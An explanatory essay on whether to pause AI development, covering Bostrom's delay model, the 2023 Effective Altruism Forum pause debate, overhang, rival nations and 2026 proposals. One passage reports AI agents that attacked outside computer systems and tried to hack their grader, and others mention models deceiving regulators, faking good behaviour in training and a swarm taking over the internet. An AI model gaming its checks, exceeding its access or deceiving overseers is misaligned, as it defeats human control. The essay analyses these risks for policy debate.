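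Other critics asked why defeating ageing should require superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an earlier medical breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. But he treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is.

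Recalculating the model's recommended wait each year would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls while the launch threshold stays fixed. Another commenter had worried that a recommended wait of three years today would still be three years if recalculated next year, since the people alive then would still have 40 years left on average. But with progress of 10 percent a year, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year, and the remaining wait drops from 9.4 years to 8.4. Endless postponement is still possible in practice, because the people in charge might keep finding reasons to put off a frightening decision, a danger Bostrom discusses.

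The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who regards Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI, gave one of the harshest responses. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) accuses Bostrom of building in an excuse, since he can tell anyone who calls the conclusion reckless that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also gives no evidence that people would accept the much higher risks in his tables.

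Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation, a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The 2025 statement against superintelligence includes a similar demand.

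Bostrom's model shows why people would struggle to agree on a launch date. With a starting extinction risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Any date a government chose would risk some people's lives against their interests.

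A supporter of speed can fairly reply that dying patients have not consented to a delay either, and a majority that votes for a long ban should have to answer this. But because voters can end a delay and cannot undo a launch that kills everyone, there is reason to require broader agreement for a launch than for a delay, at least while the delay is short and the risk remains high.

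## Whether a pause would make AI safer or more dangerous

If a pause made AI more dangerous, people would lose some safety as well as the benefits of faster development, so the trade-off depends on whether a pause would make AI safer.

A pause doesn't have to improve safety much to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented every death, a one-year delay would result in 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 percent of the people now alive. Even if only those people count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. (The threshold is higher in Bostrom's simplified model, in which 2.5 percent of people die each year.) If the true loss is an eighth of those 62 million lives, as in the more careful count earlier, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. But a pause that raised the risk by 0.1 points would double that smaller loss.

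Matthew Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. One of his critics thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve it. A pause of that length would lead to at most 310 million deaths, so if it did halve the risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the risk started above roughly 8 percent.

### The AI Pause Debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held a week-long debate about pausing AI. The main contributors included David Manheim, who wrote the opening essay; Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI; Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts; and Barnett. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted in a summary of the debate that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous,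 but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

Alexander sorted the proposals by type:

| Kind of pause | What it involves | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | All companies stop for about six months | Hardware keeps improving, and companies that obey lose ground to those that don't |
| Surgical | Leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and resume before rivals catch up | They may not know when that is, or how far ahead they are |
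| Regulatory | A regulator must approve each new frontier model | The regulator may block useful AI, or approve AI that deceives it |
| Total stop | Governments ban more capable AI altogether | Every country has to join, and enforcement gets harder as computers improve |

The organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause, although many participants had signed the 2023 letter that asked for one. In the opening essay, *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) called a temporary voluntary halt a distraction. He wanted an international agreement with a body that could ban dangerous types of model indefinitely and relax the rules as experts came to agree that a type was safe. In the meantime, countries would pass laws banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. He conceded that "acting too soon is costly", but thought a decision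 to move slowly needed justifying too.

Belrose's essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, made the most detailed case against a pause.

### Whether researchers would use the time well

Belrose argued that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they make it safe by running it, finding the faults and correcting them. A pause at the level of GPT-4, which she thought alignment researchers could already align fairly well, would stop them from doing this with anything stronger.

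Belrose cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. MIRI led the theoretical work and later admitted that it had failed. Belrose thinks some of this research did harm by spreading misleading ideas, and she says the core argument of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* aged badly. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction modern alignment research took.

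Comparing a 2023 pause with the years before 2020 is also unfair, because researchers had nothing like GPT-4 back then. During the pause they could have worked on GPT-4, and the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said it still kept them fully occupied.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he says, was like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". But he thinks the same reasoning now favours a delay, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much. Belrose's argument about feedback was therefore an argument against pausing too early, and it weakens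 as the models available for study become more capable.

Belrose's second reason for expecting little from a pause was that alignment was going well. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but they don't have that kind of access to a brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's score. Belrose called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". She argued that if an AI were secretly planning murder, training would probably weaken the plan, because murder plots don't help a model earn good ratings from people.

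Several commenters answered that a model might behave well during training only because doing so served some other goal, and that it would then earn the same ratings as an aligned one. One asked what would happen if future AI were dangerous in ways that current systems did not show. Belrose replied that without some positive reason to expect a new kind of danger, "anyone can come up with any nonsense they like".

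By 2026, the behavior of AI agents had given a reason for a pause. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the agents that attacked outside computer systems acted as what Amodei calls a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. Other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

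The agents' attempt to hack their grader is strong evidence against Belrose's claim that alignment was already going well enough for a pause to add little. Her argument works only if the score measures good behaviour, because gradient descent reinforces whatever scores well, including successful cheating. The incident doesn't show that the agents had a hidden long-term plan, and it partly supports her view about feedback, since people learned of the problem from a real system before it could do serious damage.

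### Overhang

Belrose also argues that better computer chips could let AI advance suddenly after a pause. Most pause proposals restrict the training of AI models but let companies keep developing better hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. AI developers could then train much more powerful models almost immediately. The unused capacity that builds up during a pause is called an overhang.

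Belrose argues that a sudden jump in AI capabilities is dangerous because it leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes. When progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps.

By her figures, hardware overhang would be a serious problem after a long pause but a small one after a short pause, because at the same rate chips improve by only about 15 percent in six months. Software may matter more. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has halved about every nine months. Six months of research at that pace would make training nearly 60 percent more efficient. Manheim added that companies expecting a short pause would also keep building data centres and collecting data,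 then use it all to train larger models as soon as the pause ended.

*Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* is less worried about developers catching up after a pause. In it, Bensinger argues that nobody has much idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and that the world needs a global pause lasting decades to find out. If such AI is only three years away, he thinks people will almost certainly die whether progress is smooth or sudden. Even if developers caught up so fast that a two-year pause delayed such AI by only six months, he argues, governments would have six more months to step in.

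Manheim replied with a hypothetical example in which three years of steady progress, with a 50 percent chance of controlling AI, would be better than a two-year pause followed by 18 months of rapid progress, with a 10 percent chance. This is right if steady progress offers decent odds. Someone who thinks researchers will probably succeed has a lot to lose from rapid progress after a pause, but someone as pessimistic as Bensinger has little.

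An overhang also reduces the benefits lost to a pause. If developers catch up so quickly that a two-year pause delays advanced AI by only six months, the cures that depend on it arrive about six months late. A critic who predicts this rapid catch-up can't also blame the pause for two years of lost cures.

Belrose assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, partly because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. That assumption looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the work on its successors. Amodei warns that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. A sudden jump might therefore come without any pause, and a slowdown might help prevent it. But after a pause, the chips that had piled up could run more AI systems that do research, which would make an overhang more dangerous than Belrose supposed.

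Governments could reduce the problem by restricting hardware too, or by lifting a pause gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out. But when a commenter pressed her about slowing AI in general, she called it "a more reasonable position that's a bit harder to argue against" and said the risk of overhang would be less acute.

### Rivals who keep going

Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would then move to companies elsewhere, or set up illegal labs at home that rented computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. She compared this to the race for nuclear weapons, and thought AI would be even more useful to an army.

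Manheim pointed to international bans that had worked, such as those on human cloning and ozone-damaging chemicals. A commenter answered that industry had good alternatives to those chemicals, but a country that gave up advanced AI would have no substitute. Manheim later said the debate had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, though not impossible.

Bensinger questioned why it matters who builds superintelligence first. A careful developer might avoid destroying the world with its own AI, but if it didn't know how to control a superintelligence, it couldn't safely use one to stop the next developer from destroying the world. It would do no more good than if it had shut down. On this view, losing a lead does almost no harm. The worry about rivals is much stronger for people who think careful companies can build superintelligence safely and careless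 ones can't.

Stein-Perlman worried that if China caught up, the larger number of leading developers would find it harder to cooperate near the end. He did not think Chinese labs were necessarily less safe than Western ones. He also worried that the United States might see China catching up and abandon its pause early, releasing the overhang at a bad moment.

Governments could still negotiate a pause. Alexander pointed out that they could draft a treaty and sign it only once enough other countries had agreed. If China refused, there would be no pause, which is less harmful than a pause that only careful countries obey.

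How long one side could safely pause depends on its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long" (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These claims are compatible, since a lead can give one country time for a short pause, but a long pause needs China's agreement. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement to stop.

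### A pause that never ends

A global pause would also bind rivals, but Barnett worried that governments might never lift it. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite pause, partly because of what happened in Germany after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The country announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which later became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. A regulator could also cause an indefinite pause unintentionally by tightening its rules until nobody could meet them.

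Barnett acknowledges that other moratoriums, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, ended quickly. AI might be different because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it can hide its intentions. If governments demand proof before they lift a pause, he thinks they could wait decades. A growing overhang would give them another reason not to lift it.

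Enforcement would also become more intrusive. Barnett notes that, based on one estimate of the human brain's computation, it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with computing power that cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, a decade of technical progress could offset the increase. Governments would then have to monitor small groups of researchers and stop them from sharing ideas, perhaps through a worldwide police state. Belrose considers permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe, so she thinks even a pause that every country joined would do more harm than good.

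Alexander thought this fear was misplaced, because global treaties usually fail because countries ignore them or refuse to sign. Manheim added that no arms treaty had produced a world tyranny. Using an online forecasting tool, Alexander found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed his expected date for transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. Still, he admitted that people a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively California restricts house-building without a police state.

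A permanent pause would also leave the world exposed to dangers that AI might have reduced. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI, humanity had at least a 50 percent chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, with engineered diseases the most likely cause of death. A commenter who checked his sources on social decline found that they gave far too little support for so high a figure. Alexander concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to these other risks.

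### How long to pause, and when

How long a pause needs to be depends partly on how fast safety work goes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that using AI to do alignment research could help a great deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it.

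Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At the earlier count of about 21,000 deaths for each day of delay, two or three days could still mean 40,000 to 65,000 more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would be expected to save more lives than that.

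Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic is trying, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule about how companies use new models can delay automation longer than a one-off delay in training can, though by far less than the year or two Amodei wants.

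The AI Futures Project would go much further. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

Bostrom would wait to pause until researchers have AGI to test, at which point his model favours a short pause. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

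His list of ways a pause could go wrong includes overhang, migration to less careful countries, totalitarian enforcement and a permanent ban. He adds several that Belrose did not stress:

- An early pause achieves nothing, and people are then less willing to accept a later one.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into military programmes, where there is less public oversight.
- Companies spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing for safety.
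- The pause causes a recession, and people fight harder over what is left.
- Campaigners become violent, or AI companies unite against safety researchers.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these problems, so readers can infer little from the length of the list about how likely a pause is to backfire. An unsuccessful campaign for a pause could also cause some of them. He notes that such a campaign might do some good too, for example by attracting money to safety research.

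Waiting for the best moment to pause is risky because developers may not recognise it. Another contribution to the 2023 debate proposed agreeing in advance to pause if tests found that a model had dangerous abilities. A commenter objected that tests might miss the danger, and that companies and governments could need a long time to organise a halt after a failed test. Preparing early would help them halt sooner, whichever date they chose. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers are level as dangerous AI approaches, both should suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. The two sides would have to negotiate and test those inspections well in advance.
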